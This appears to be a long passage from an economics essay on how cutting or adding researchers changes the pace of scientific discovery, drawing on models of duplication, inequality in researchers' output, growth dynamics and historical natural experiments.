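As a field grows, the share of its papers that are highly disruptive falls steeply, but their number still rises. A field with 100 times as many papers produces about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, an elasticity of about 0.4. Growing from 10,000 papers to 100,000 less than doubles the number of highly disruptive papers. These figures support strongly diminishing returns, but not the idea that large fields would make more breakthroughs if they shrank. Chu and Evans warn that limiting the number of articles without changing other incentives could lead researchers to choose safe work over novel work.

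It is also unclear whether size is the cause. Fields usually grow as they age, and an old field may have a settled list of classics for good reasons. Chu and Evans's *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* reports that size still mattered after allowing for the year. Publishing ten times as many papers raised the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing did. By that estimate, publishing a tenth fewer papers would lower the correlation by about 0.004, which is negligible. But some of the effect seems reversible, because individual scientists cited the classics more often when their field was larger.

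Citations are an imperfect measure of progress. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about the study, calls the hypothesis very plausible but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can check. The gene-editing method CRISPR and deep learning both spread quickly through very large fields. If crowding mainly holds back new theories, cutting the number of researchers would relieve that effect more in theoretical subjects than in those that depend on new instruments and methods.

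### Steps that have to wait

Some work cannot start until other work has finished. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists delays of this kind in biology, including ethics approval, data-sharing agreements, visas for foreign trainees and peer review. Each can take months, and some take years.

Computer scientists describe the effect of such steps with Amdahl's law. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence and p workers divide the rest equally, the job goes faster than it would with one worker by a factor of

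1 / (s + (1 − s)/p)

A book by Vivek Kale, excerpted by Taylor & Francis, gives an example in which 100 processors speed up a program by a factor of only about 50, because 1 percent of the program can't run in parallel. If the same were true of 100 researchers, losing ten of them would slow the work by about 5 percent, and losing 50 would slow it by about 33 percent. The elasticity is about 0.5 with 100 researchers and approaches 1 as the group gets smaller, because the work that people can share then takes up most of the time.

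However, a delay in one project need not hold back a whole field. A biologist who is waiting for approval can work on something else, and twice as many biologists can have twice as many projects awaiting approval. Having to work in sequence lowers λ only when projects depend on one another. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to recognise when a crash programme could produce advanced AI, argues that large sums speed up progress more easily when several approaches can proceed side by side than when each step depends on the one before.

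In Trammell's example of the robot factory, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once. He calls such tools "parallelization technology", meaning anything that lets people divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. Useful effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

With this ceiling, adding people beyond a certain number achieves nothing until the tools improve. With a constant λ of 0.4, enough researchers can always reach any rate of progress, though doubling the rate takes nearly six times as many and multiplying it by ten takes about 316 times as many. The two also differ when a field shrinks, as the table shows for a field of 1,000 researchers. It assumes that today's tools can keep 700 of them usefully occupied and that progress is proportional to effort below that number.

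| Researchers left | Progress with λ = 0.4 (%) | Progress with a ceiling at 700 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 96 | 100 |
| 700 | 87 | 100 |
| 500 | 76 | 71 |
| 100 | 40 | 14 |

A field with more researchers than its ceiling can lose the extra ones without slowing discovery, but once it falls below the ceiling, further losses have their full effect. Those who leave may include the people who maintain the simulators, databases and shared code, and losing them also lowers the ceiling.

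Trammell thinks ceilings have mattered little so far, because tools for dividing up research have usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the bigger constraint. His concern is with AI systems that could multiply research effort very quickly. If he is right about the past, few human fields could lose researchers without slowing discovery. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a growing population of researchers could take on the easily divided tasks first. λ would then fall between the two columns of the table, declining gradually as the field grew and rising again as it shrank.

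### What larger fields do better

Larger fields also have advantages that raise λ. They can support a specialist in every technique and share the cost of an expensive instrument among many users, and colleagues catch each other's mistakes. If half the researchers left, a field might have nobody who knew how to run a particular machine, and work that depended on it would stop.

The effect is strongest when a discovery needs several advances from different people. Suppose a result requires two independent advances, each with a 10 percent chance of appearing this year. The chance that both appear is 1 percent. If halving the field's effort halves each chance, the chance of both falls to 0.25 percent. The field loses three quarters of such results, which corresponds to a λ of 2.

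Help of this kind affects λ only if it comes from people working at the same time. A protein structure published ten years ago is part of existing knowledge and remains available after its discoverer leaves. In structural biology, help from contemporaries and help from existing knowledge can overlap. A rival's success can make part of a team's work redundant and the rest easier. Hill and Stein found that teams who lost a race before finishing often used the winner's structure to help solve their own, and went on to analyse what the protein does.

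Any measured λ combines these advantages with the effects of crowding. If each 1 percent increase in researchers makes everyone 0.4 percent less productive through crowding and 0.2 percent more productive through shared tools and advice, λ is 1 − 0.4 + 0.2, or 0.8. Two fields with the same λ could therefore respond differently to the same cut, because removing the operators of a shared facility slows discovery far more than removing people who were competing for the same results.

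### Estimates of λ outside AI

Economists have estimated λ many times by comparing countries, industries or years with different amounts of research. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined these estimates statistically and found an average of around 0.2. Taken literally, that means a 10 percent cut in research effort reduces the discovery rate by about 2 percent, and halving effort reduces it by about 13 percent.

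The estimates vary widely around the average. They were higher when a study measured effort by the number of people employed in research, and lower when it included only rich countries. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that published results are not a fair sample of all the results researchers obtained.

Estimates were also higher in studies that used instrumental variables, a method that relies on changes in research effort that have an outside cause. Random errors in measuring effort usually push its estimated effect towards zero, and a good instrument removes that distortion. Studies that measure effort by spending also underestimate λ when part of a larger budget goes on higher pay, unless they adjust for wages as Bloom and colleagues do.

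Fort and colleagues get somewhat higher estimates, between about 0.26 and 0.48, from the patents of individual firms. But patents vary enormously in value, and a firm that expands may patent a smaller share of what it finds. A firm with a bigger budget may also hire researchers away from its rivals, which increases its own patents but not the field's total.

Literal duplication cannot explain values of λ this low. If only about 3 percent of discoveries have a second finder, duplication alone would lower λ to about 0.97, so the rest of the gap must come from weaker projects, the burden of keeping up, differences in researchers' ability or errors in the data. The higher estimates from instrumental variables suggest that data errors explain a substantial part of the gap. If a random tenth of the researchers in an ordinary field were removed, a loss of 5 to 10 percent of discoveries would fit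 the direct evidence on duplication better than the 2 percent that the average estimate implies.

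## How much does the marginal researcher add compared with the average one?

Some researchers produce far more than others, so a cut does much less harm if it falls on the least productive. But it is hard to measure how far below average those researchers are, and even harder to identify them in advance.

### How unequal is scientific output?

In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors who wrote one paper, about 25 wrote two and one wrote ten. If the rule holds exactly, about 61 percent of authors write just one paper.

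Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, claimed in the 1960s that half of a field's papers come from the square root of its number of authors. In a field of 10,000 authors, 100 people would write half the papers. If the field grew to 40,000 authors, that group would only double, to 200. Lotka's rule is much less extreme. In the field of 10,000, it implies that more than 800 authors would write half the papers, assuming nobody wrote more than about 80.

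In a more recent count by Ioannidis and colleagues, cited by the blog Nintil, about 15 million scientists published something between 1996 and 2011, but only 1 percent published every year. That 1 percent accounted for 40 percent of all papers and 87 percent of papers with more than 1,000 citations. Many of these scientists probably ran large laboratories where junior colleagues did much of the work, so removing the juniors would reduce the leaders' output too.

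### Could science manage with fewer scientists?

In 1972 the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the "Ortega hypothesis", the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's claim that science advances largely through the work of ordinary scientists. According to Nintil, they took the most-cited paper by each of 84 physicists and looked at whom it cited. Physicists at nine leading departments made up 21 percent of the profession but received 60 percent of these citations. Physicists with at least one award made up 26 percent and received 70 percent. Papers of minor importance also mostly cited elite physicists.

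The Coles tentatively concluded that physics might progress just as fast with fewer physicists, and discussed halving the number of new PhDs. Their figures alone support only a weaker claim. The 74 percent of physicists without awards received 30 percent of the citations, or about 0.4 times the average per person. If a tenth of all physicists left, chosen at random from this group, physics would lose work that received about 4 percent of the citations.

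The Coles reduced the 4 percent to nothing by arguing that ordinary scientists have many "functional equivalents", other people who could do the same work. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann would be hard to replace, but someone he cited once would not. This is a good argument about losing one person, but it is weaker for a large cut, which may remove the equivalents as well.

In *Testing the Ortega hypothesis*, MacRoberts and MacRoberts (1987) argued that the citation data used to test the hypothesis were faulty, and recommended suspending any policy that relied on them. According to Nintil, their main complaint was that bibliographies leave out much of what influenced a paper. If a paper builds on ten others, later authors may cite only that paper, and the ten earlier contributions go uncounted. Nintil replies that fuller bibliographies might favour the elite even more, because scientists often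 use a famous method without citing its inventors.

Fame could also attract citations that the work did not earn. Nintil describes a study by Azoulay and colleagues of biologists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious American funder. Papers they had published in the year before the appointment gained about three extra citations each, and older papers gained none. Fame therefore seems to explain little of the inequality in citations. But a citation shows only that an author used a result, not whether someone else would have supplied it.

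Stephen Cole later changed his mind. In *Little science, big science revisited* (1985), Cole and Meyer examined the assistant professors American physics departments hired between 1963 and 1975. Hiring rose sharply in the early 1960s, then fell sharply. If departments had hired the best candidates first, the smaller cohorts should have contained a larger share of successful physicists. Under Price's square-root rule, halving a cohort would reduce the number of successful physicists by only 29 percent.

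The share of recruits whose work received at least one citation within three years of appointment stayed roughly constant, so halving the cohort halved the number of contributors. By this measure, the marginal recruit contributed as much as the average one. In *Dissertation Paths*, Angrist and Diederichs similarly found that the total research output of economics doctoral students rose in proportion to enrolment.

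One citation is a low bar, and Cole and Meyer's result has more than one explanation. Departments may have been unable to tell good candidates from the best ones, or the shortage of jobs may have driven strong candidates into other careers, a danger the Coles had noted in 1972. In the second case, a smaller field would lose good people along with weak ones, however well departments chose among the remaining applicants.

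### A worked example

In 1957 William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, found that the output of scientists at two American national laboratories followed a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. Most people therefore produce little and a few produce a great deal. The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, measures this inequality. If σ is 1, the median researcher produces 61 percent as much as the average one, and a researcher at the 10th percentile produces 17 percent as much as the average.

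The least productive share p of researchers then supply this share of the total:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − σ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For the bottom half of researchers, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, so with σ at 1 they supply Φ(−1), or about 16 percent, of the field's research effort, counting each person by ability. If the field loses them, 84 percent of that effort remains. With λ at 0.5, the discovery rate falls by about 8 percent, to √0.84 of its former level.

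| Who leaves | Fall in discovery rate, λ = 1 (%) | Fall in discovery rate, λ = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Least productive tenth | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Random tenth | 10 | 5.1 |
| Most productive tenth | 39 | 22 |
| Least productive half | 16 | 8 |
| Random half | 50 | 29 |
| Most productive half | 84 | 60 |

At a λ of 0.5, losing the top half of researchers slows discovery more than seven times as much as losing the bottom half. Losing only the top tenth slows it more than twice as much as losing the bottom half. But these figures treat each person's output as entirely their own. If the top half rely on the bottom half to run experiments and write code, losing the bottom half slows discovery by more than 8 percent.

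The result also depends on σ. Earnings are less unequal than scientific output, and Ekerdt and Wu's figures imply a σ of about 0.65 for the earnings of American researchers in 2017. If research ability were no more unequal than earnings, the bottom half of researchers would supply 26 percent of the effort, and losing them would slow discovery by about 14 percent.

### What people who change jobs reveal

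Ekerdt and Wu use earnings to infer the ability of marginal researchers. In their model, people decide whether to go to college, and graduates then choose between research and other work based on where their skills are worth most to them. When research expands, it draws in people who would previously have chosen other work. These recruits are not necessarily worse at research, since a talented banker might have made a talented physicist. Ekerdt and Wu therefore looked at people for whom the choice between research and other work was close.

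A US government survey covered many of the same graduates in 2010, 2013 and 2015. About 24 percent of researchers left research between one survey and the next. Before leaving, they had earned about 8 percent less than the researchers who stayed. Graduates who moved into research had previously earned nearly 20 percent more than other non-researchers. People near the boundary between research and other work therefore seem somewhat weaker than the average researcher but stronger than the average graduate outside research.

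The 8 percent gap is small. If pay reflects research ability, someone who leaves is about 94 percent as able as the average researcher. If a tenth of researchers were cut and all were like this, research effort would fall by about 9.4 percent, compared with 10 percent for a random cut. Pay probably understates the gap in ability, though, because few employers pay a scientist ten times as much for making ten times as many discoveries.

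The expansion of college education had a much larger effect. Between 1960 and 2017, graduates rose from about 10 percent of the American workforce to 37 percent. The number of researchers rose about sixfold, and their share of the workforce grew from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. Over the same period, earnings became much more unequal among graduates, including researchers. Ekerdt and Wu interpret this as a sign that colleges were admitting people from further down the range of ability. They estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by about 49 percent. The decline was slightly offset because a shrinking share of graduates went into research.

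On these figures, the share of workers in research more than doubled, but research effort per worker, adjusted for ability, rose by only about a fifth. Each additional researcher therefore added, on average, little more than a quarter of what today's average researcher supplies. This is far below the 94 percent for people who change jobs, because the comparison is with a workforce in which far fewer people went to college. A funding cut moves researchers into other graduate jobs but leaves their education unchanged, so the evidence from job changes is the better guide to who would leave.

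The fall in ability accounts for part of the long decline in research productivity. With six times as many researchers and roughly constant growth, productivity per researcher fell about sixfold. If the average researcher is half as able as before, research effort rose only threefold, leaving a threefold decline to explain. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by graduates' average wage, but this does not fully correct for the fall in ability. That wage falls when average ability falls, so the calculation still overstates the number of effective researchers.

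If technology grows by 1.5 percent a year, Ekerdt and Wu's correction reduces β from 1.72 to 0.93. Since they set λ to 1, the return to research, r, rises from 0.58 to 1.08. A permanent loss of a tenth of ability-adjusted effort would then eventually leave technology about 11 percent below its former path instead of 6 percent. The same estimate therefore suggests a smaller loss from removing weak researchers but a larger long-run loss from removing researchers at random.

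Ekerdt and Wu also distinguish this composition effect from a low λ. Average ability falls when research takes a larger share of the workforce. If the population doubled and the share stayed the same, average ability would not change, but researchers could still duplicate more of each other's work.

The weakest part of the estimate is its assumption that changes in who went to college caused the whole rise in earnings inequality among graduates. Technology and changes in how firms set pay could also have contributed. Ekerdt and Wu's supplement, updated in 2026, contains two other signs of declining ability. Scientists and engineers in a national sample first interviewed in 1997 had lower and more varied aptitude scores than those in a 1979 sample, a change that did not appear among other workers. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 42 percent fewer citations than those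 who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for year, technology and number of co-inventors. Ekerdt and Wu caution that the later inventors may have had less experience or more to learn before they could contribute.

Denmark provides more direct evidence. Ekerdt and Wu report that Akcigit, Pearce and Prato found that the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially when the country expanded its PhD programmes after 2002.

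### Can anyone identify the marginal researcher in advance?

The worked example assumes that whoever chooses which researchers to remove knows exactly how much each one will produce. In practice, they have to predict it. If the correlation between the logarithms of predicted and actual output is ρ, the fraction p of researchers with the lowest predicted output supplies Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ρσ) of the total. The table shows the effect on the discovery rate, again with σ = 1 and λ = 0.5.

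| Correlation, ρ | Loss from cutting a tenth (%) | Loss from cutting half (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 8 |

Even a poor prediction of researchers' output is useful when the cut is small. If the prediction has a correlation of 0.3, cutting the lowest-ranked tenth of researchers loses over 40 percent less output than cutting a tenth at random, because few of the best researchers rank at the very bottom.

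Peer reviewers can predict success, though not very precisely. Nintil cites work by Li and Agha on grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Among funded applicants with similar backgrounds, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 7 percent fewer publications and 15 percent fewer citations. If the natural log of citations has a standard deviation of 1, the citation figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. Reviewers probably predict better across all applicants, because the funded ones have similar scores.

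Professors seem to be good at ranking future economists. In *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?*, Angrist, Diederichs and Ellison (2026) studied applicants to MIT's doctoral programme, including those who went elsewhere, and found that the admissions committee's rankings were a "remarkably strong predictor" of long-run research success. In most years the sample consisted of the 190 to 200 highest-rated applicants (Angrist et al., *Data Appendix*, 2026), so the committee was distinguishing among strong candidates. The rankings were also made early, when most files had been read by only one or two professors.

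Yet many of the people such committees admit do little research. CEPR's *Do superstar advisors create star students?* reports that half of the PhDs from elite economics programmes publish almost nothing in the six years after graduating. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) goes too far in treating similar figures as a severe failure of screening, because output is so unequal that the typical graduate would publish little even if every programme admitted the best applicants, and because some graduates choose careers outside research. A department could admit only the productive half and lose almost no research, but it would have to identify them at admission.

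It is easier to predict which researchers will do influential work once they have a track record. Cole and Meyer found that physicists whose early work was cited were far more likely than others to go on producing influential work. A hiring freeze shuts out the people with the shortest track records, so it is closer to a random cut than one based on a review of established researchers would be.

A field will tend to lose its weaker researchers when people leave voluntarily, but not when laboratories close suddenly. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that more able authors have longer publishing careers. Similarly, Ekerdt and Wu found that those who left research had earned less.

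### Removing a person and removing a post

When a researcher leaves, someone else often takes the job. The field then loses only the difference in their output, plus the work lost while the post is vacant and the newcomer is trained. If the employer abolishes the post instead, its holder may move to another job and displace someone weaker, who displaces someone weaker still, until the marginal researcher leaves the field.

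Suppose the average researcher makes one discovery a year and the marginal researcher makes 0.6. Suppose also that the best candidate without a post would make 0.6 if given one, and that researchers do not duplicate each other's work.

| What happens to an average researcher | Discoveries lost per year |
|---|---|
| Leaves research, and a new recruit fills the post | 0.4 |
| Loses the post but displaces the marginal researcher elsewhere | 0.6 |
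| Leaves research, and the post disappears too | 1.0 |

If the marginal researcher made only 0.2 discoveries, abolishing the post would reduce discoveries by 0.2, but losing the person and refilling the post would reduce them by 0.8. So the weaker the marginal researcher is, the less harm a field takes from losing posts and the more it takes from losing people. Losing an exceptional scientist does great harm even if dozens of people apply for the vacancy, which is why economists have studied dismissals and sudden deaths of leading scientists.

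Places in training programmes work in a similar way, except that holding one can change how much a person produces. The Coles noted that 80 percent of American Nobel laureates received their doctorates from nine universities. Such figures combine the effect of the training with the talent of the people admitted. To separate the two, Angrist and colleagues compared graduates whom MIT's admissions committee had ranked similarly and who had applied to similar sets of schools. Graduates of eight elite programmes still produced 60 to 75 percent more publications, weighted by impact, than comparable graduates of other American programmes.

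If the training causes this difference, a student who has to study elsewhere produces about 40 percent less over the long run. In that case, if an elite programme cut ten places and all ten students went to other schools, economics would lose about as much research as four of the programme's graduates produce. If those schools did not expand, they would turn away ten weaker applicants, and the field would lose those applicants' research as well.

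Such replacement requires other posts to move to and other candidates to fill vacancies. If one university closes a laboratory, its best scientists will probably find work elsewhere in the field. If every university cuts at once, many of those scientists will find no vacancy, and some of the strongest may leave research before the marginal researchers do.

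## How does the effect of a cut change over time?

A permanent cut slows a field most at the start. The field's rate of progress then recovers, because fewer researchers use up the easy problems more slowly. After some years, those who remain are working on easier problems than they would have been if nobody had left. The field stays behind where it would have been without the cut, and how far behind depends mainly on whether research effort keeps growing afterward.

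### A field with a constant staff

The simplest case is the field used to illustrate the logarithmic law, which has 100 problems in each tenfold range of difficulty. Suppose its 430 researchers have solved the easiest 200 problems. The next problem takes about 100 researcher-years, so they solve about four a year. If half of them leave permanently, the remaining 215 solve about two a year.

| Years after the cut | Solved since, 430 researchers | Solved since, 215 researchers | Researcher-years for the next problem, 430 researchers | Researcher-years for the next problem, 215 researchers |
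|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 110 | 105 |
| 10 | 30 | 17 | 199 | 150 |
| 100 | 104 | 77 | 1,090 | 595 |

After a century, the smaller field solves 0.36 problems a year and the larger one 0.39. The smaller field has half as many people but solves problems 92 percent as fast, because its problems are little more than half as hard.

The smaller field never falls more than about 30 solutions behind, because its total past effort is always at least half that of the larger field and, under the logarithmic law, each doubling of total effort adds about 30 solutions. But its delay in reaching the same number of solutions grows without limit. Counting from the cut, the larger field takes 10 years to find 30 more solutions, and the smaller field takes 20. To find 104 more, they take 100 and 200 years.

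Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, solves the idea production function for any history of research effort. With the scale constant θ included, the solution is

A(t)^β = A(0)^β + β · θ · ∫ L^λ dt

where the integral runs from 0 to t. The level of technology therefore depends on where the field started and on all the effort since, adjusted for duplication. If effort is constant, the integral is just L^λ · t, so the time needed to reach any given goal is proportional to 1/L^λ. Cutting effort by a fraction c multiplies that time by (1 − c)^(−λ). With λ at 1, halving the staff postpones a goal that was 30 years away to 60 years. With λ at 0.4, the goal takes about 40 years.

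### A field whose effort is growing

Research effort has grown for decades in most of the cases that economists have studied. If effort grows at a rate n, technology eventually grows at a steady rate of λn/β. Now suppose a fraction c of the effort disappears permanently and the remainder goes on growing at n. The growth rate of technology drops at once to q = (1 − c)^λ of its former value. Jones's solution then gives the position t years later:

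growth rate ÷ former growth rate = q / (q + (1 − q) · e^(−λnt))

years behind the old path = −ln(q + (1 − q) · e^(−λnt)) / (λn)

The table applies these formulas to a field that loses half its effort, which otherwise grows by 4 percent a year.

| Years after the cut | Growth rate, λ = 1 (% of former) | Years behind, λ = 1 | Growth rate, λ = 0.4 (% of former) | Years behind, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
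| 0 | 50 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| 10 | 60 | 4.5 | 79 | 2.3 |
| 25 | 73 | 9.5 | 82 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 88 | 14.2 | 87 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 98 | 16.9 | 94 | 13.4 |
| Eventually | 100 | 17.3 | 100 | 17.3 |

A crowded field (λ = 0.4) loses less at first than an uncrowded one but takes longer to recover. Fifty years after the cut, its growth rate is no closer to normal than the uncrowded field's. Both fields end up about 17 years behind where they would have been without the cut.

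The difficulty exponent β, which does not appear in the table, determines how much technology those 17 years represent. Technology eventually settles at (1 − c)^r times the level it would otherwise have had, where r is λ/β. Halving research effort would therefore leave technology about 20 percent lower if r is 0.32, the US figure, and 50 percent lower if r is 1.

Growth also recovers from a cut more slowly than it falls back after a boost. Jones calculates how long growth takes to move halfway back to its long-run rate. If that rate is 1 percent and β is 3, growth that a boost has raised to 2 percent takes 14 years to fall halfway back. The same formula gives 37 years for growth to recover halfway from 0.5 percent. Extra researchers use up a field's easier problems quickly, but a field that has lost researchers takes longer to benefit from the problems it left unsolved.

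Economists call such changes "level effects", because the growth rate eventually returns to normal while the level of technology stays higher or lower. The temporary change in growth can be large and can last for most of a lifetime. Jones estimates that US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1950, and attributes more than 80 percent of that growth to changes that cannot continue forever, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people in research.

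### Why the lasting delay depends only on how fast effort grows

The eventual delay D is the time the field needs to regrow what it lost. Immediately after the cut, effort is (1 − c) of its former level. It gets back to that level when

(1 − c) · e^(nD) = 1

which gives

D = ln(1/(1 − c)) / n

In the example, the field takes 17 years to regain the research effort it had the day before the cut. From then on, it follows its old staffing plan 17 years late. The exponents λ and β, which describe how effort turns into discoveries, are the same with or without the cut. So if one history of effort is a delayed copy of another, its discoveries are delayed by the same amount.

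The copy is not exact at first. The table shows the halved field less than 17 years behind for the first century because it also made discoveries during those 17 years. These early discoveries matter less as later, much larger efforts add to the total.

Effort in AI research has been growing far faster than 4 percent a year. In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that it triples every year, with both staff and computing power growing at about that rate. This makes n equal to ln 3, or about 1.10, so halving effort would eventually cause a delay of 0.63 years, or about 7.5 months. They also assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which makes r equal to 1. After the cut, developers would eventually need twice as much training compute as on the old path to reach the same capability at the same date.

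| Growth in effort | Delay from a 10% cut | Delay from a 50% cut | Delay from a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 11 years | 69 years | 230 years |
| 4% a year | 2.6 years | 17 years | 58 years |
| Tripling each year | 5 weeks | 7.5 months | 2.1 years |

The delays in the bottom row are short because effort is assumed to keep tripling from the smaller base. If effort stopped growing after the cut, every later goal would take (1 − c)^(−λ) times as long as it would with constant effort at the level before the cut. So if a shortage of money or chips ended the tripling, an earlier cut would cause much longer delays.

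The growth rate of research effort is uncertain for the US economy too. The 23-fold rise since the 1930s averages a little over 4 percent a year. The number of researchers grew more slowly between 1960 and 2017, by 3.1 percent a year, and at that rate a halving would cause a delay of 22 years. Adjusting for the fall in average ability that Ekerdt and Wu estimated lowers the growth to 1.9 percent a year and lengthens the delay to 36 years. Jones expects the share of people in research to stop rising eventually. If research effort then grew only as fast as the labour force, and the labour force grew by 1 percent a year, the delay would be 69 years.

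A cut that also lowers the growth rate of effort does more harm, because the field falls further behind every year instead of settling at a fixed delay. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a one-time change in the level of effort and a lasting change in its growth rate, using a model of a whole economy. Doubling the share of workers in research from 10 to 20 percent raised the annual growth of technology by up to 0.76 percentage points in the first ten years, but the effect eventually disappeared. Raising population growth from 2 to 3 percent a year raised the growth of technology by 0.64 points permanently. A funder that dismisses a tenth of its researchers once is making the first kind of change, and if it also hires fewer new researchers every year, relative to the size of the field, it is making the second as well.

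The fraction c must also be calculated from the research effort of everyone whose discoveries the field can use. Jones warns against applying the model to single countries, because Luxembourg and Singapore also grow from ideas invented elsewhere. If a country with a fifth of the world's effort in some field halves its own research, world effort falls by a tenth. At 4 percent growth, the field ends up 2.6 years behind, compared with 17 years if the whole world halved its effort. The country may lose more if its firms and universities become worse at using foreign discoveries.

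### Temporary cuts

Suppose a field halves its effort for ten years and then returns to the staff it would have had without the cut. With λ at 1 and effort otherwise growing by 4 percent a year, the field is 4.5 years behind when the researchers return. Technology then grows about 20 percent faster than it would have without the cut, because the full staff is working on easier problems. The field is about three years behind ten years after the researchers return, and less than one year behind after 40 years.

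Le Van and colleagues report that decreases in research spending have the opposite effect of increases. When they increased spending for ten years, technology grew faster during the increase and slower afterwards, with no lasting effect.

How much the effect of a cut fades depends on whether research effort is growing. In a growing field, the missing work becomes a small part of the total, and the larger staff of later years can do it quickly. In a field with a constant staff, halving effort for ten years removes five years of work if λ is 1, and every later discovery comes five years late. The gap in the level of technology still shrinks, but only because five years of work produces less progress as the problems get harder.

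### What the model leaves out

A temporary funding cut can reduce research effort for decades, because a field has to train new researchers. The calculation for a temporary cut leaves this out by assuming that researchers return as soon as the funding does. If careers last 35 years and a field admits no students for three years, it loses about 9 percent of its future workforce, and the gap lasts until those students would have retired. Recruiting from other fields could fill some of the gap, but those fields would then lose researchers.

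Teams and laboratories can also take longer to rebuild than to close. Members of a dispersed team take other jobs, and a laboratory that has sold its instruments or lost its animal colonies cannot resume an experiment where it stopped. Suppose the field that halved its effort for ten years gets its money back on time but needs another ten years to fully restore its staff. If effort stays at half of what it would have been without the cut for that second decade, the field will end the decade about eight years behind, instead of three.

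In Jones's equation, knowledge never shrinks. Le Van and colleagues instead assume that 2 percent of it becomes obsolete each year, meaning that it loses its economic value. Stopping all research for ten years would then reduce the stock by about 18 percent. If people also forgot know-how, the loss would be larger, and this matters most when a whole field halts.

Recovery is also not always smooth in their model. A field can overshoot and then alternate between fast and slow innovation if existing knowledge makes new ideas much harder to find and also becomes obsolete quickly. In their main illustration, half of all knowledge becomes obsolete each period, and they describe such cases as illustrations of fast obsolescence. The estimates of β for the US economy lie within the range where their model is stable, so steady recovery is the better assumption for most fields.

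### When a delay is a serious loss

In the model, a cut postpones discoveries but never prevents them. This fits research on things that disappear less well than research on mathematical theorems or protein structures, which will be the same whenever someone works them out. If nobody records a language before its last speaker dies, or studies a species before it becomes extinct, later researchers may have nothing to study.

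A delay can also be harmful when the discovery is certain to come. If a treatment would save 10,000 lives a year and arrives two years late, 20,000 people die whom it would have saved, even though every later patient receives it. A vaccine that arrives after an epidemic has ended may do little good. A two-year delay in dating an ancient manuscript may harm almost no one.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models how pausing all science for one year would affect survival. Chances of survival would not change at first, because research takes time to affect medicine. After that lag, people would live as if medical science were part of a year behind, for their whole lives if they were born later and for their remaining years if they were already alive. The delay would not fade in this model, whereas it would in a field where growing effort quickly made up the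 lost research.

The same pause also delays the start of a "time of perils", when new technology makes the world more dangerous. People are safer during the extra year before it begins, so the model's net estimate has to include both that benefit and the harm from worse medicine.

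## What happened when many scientists left or joined a field?

Wars, purges and migrations have changed the number of scientists in some fields far faster than funding usually does. Economists treat these events as natural experiments because their causes had little to do with how promising the research was. The best-studied cases include the dismissal of Jewish scientists in Nazi Germany, the arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the United States, and the early deaths of leading biologists.

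None of these cases measures λ directly. The studies compare people, departments or subfields that an event hit hard with others that it mostly missed. If a discovery moves from a department that lost staff to one that did not, the comparison shows a loss even though science as a whole has lost nothing.

### Colleagues, students and coauthors

Between 1933 and 1940, the Nazi government dismissed more than 1,000 Jewish scientists, along with others it considered politically unreliable, according to Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science citation database. Many of them were leaders in their fields. Some departments lost many scientists while others lost none, and the economist Fabian Waldinger used these differences to study what happened to the scientists who stayed.

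*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Professors did not become measurably less productive when their department lost colleagues, even very eminent ones.

Doctoral students did suffer when their universities lost good faculty. In an earlier version of the paper, Waldinger reports that the quality of the local faculty mattered a great deal for students but not for professors, whose productivity depended on the quality of their coauthors. He attributes this to young researchers not yet having a professional network outside their own university. Part of the harm from losing a good teacher may therefore appear only years later, when the students would have been doing their best work.

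Scientists also produce less after an eminent coauthor dies. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. They compared these scientists' coauthors at US medical schools with similar coauthors of eminent scientists who were still alive. After the deaths, the coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover.

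Each star had 47 of these coauthors on average. If all 47 were equally productive, a 5 to 8 percent fall in their output equals the total output of two to four of them. The field lost roughly that much on top of the star's own work. This estimate somewhat overstates the loss, because it counts a lost paper twice if two of the coauthors would have written it together.

The fall was steeper for coauthors who worked on topics close to the star's, and for coauthors of heavily cited stars. It was no steeper if the star had been well connected at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. Losing the star's ideas therefore seems to have hurt coauthors more than losing any help with funding. This may also explain why German professors did not suffer when they lost colleagues in their own department, since people in the same department often work on quite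 different problems.

### Scientists and buildings

Allied bombing later destroyed some German university buildings and spared others. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses this to compare the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings. Losing 10 percent of the scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for losing 10 percent of the buildings. Output was still lower in the long run after the loss of scientists, but not after the loss of buildings.

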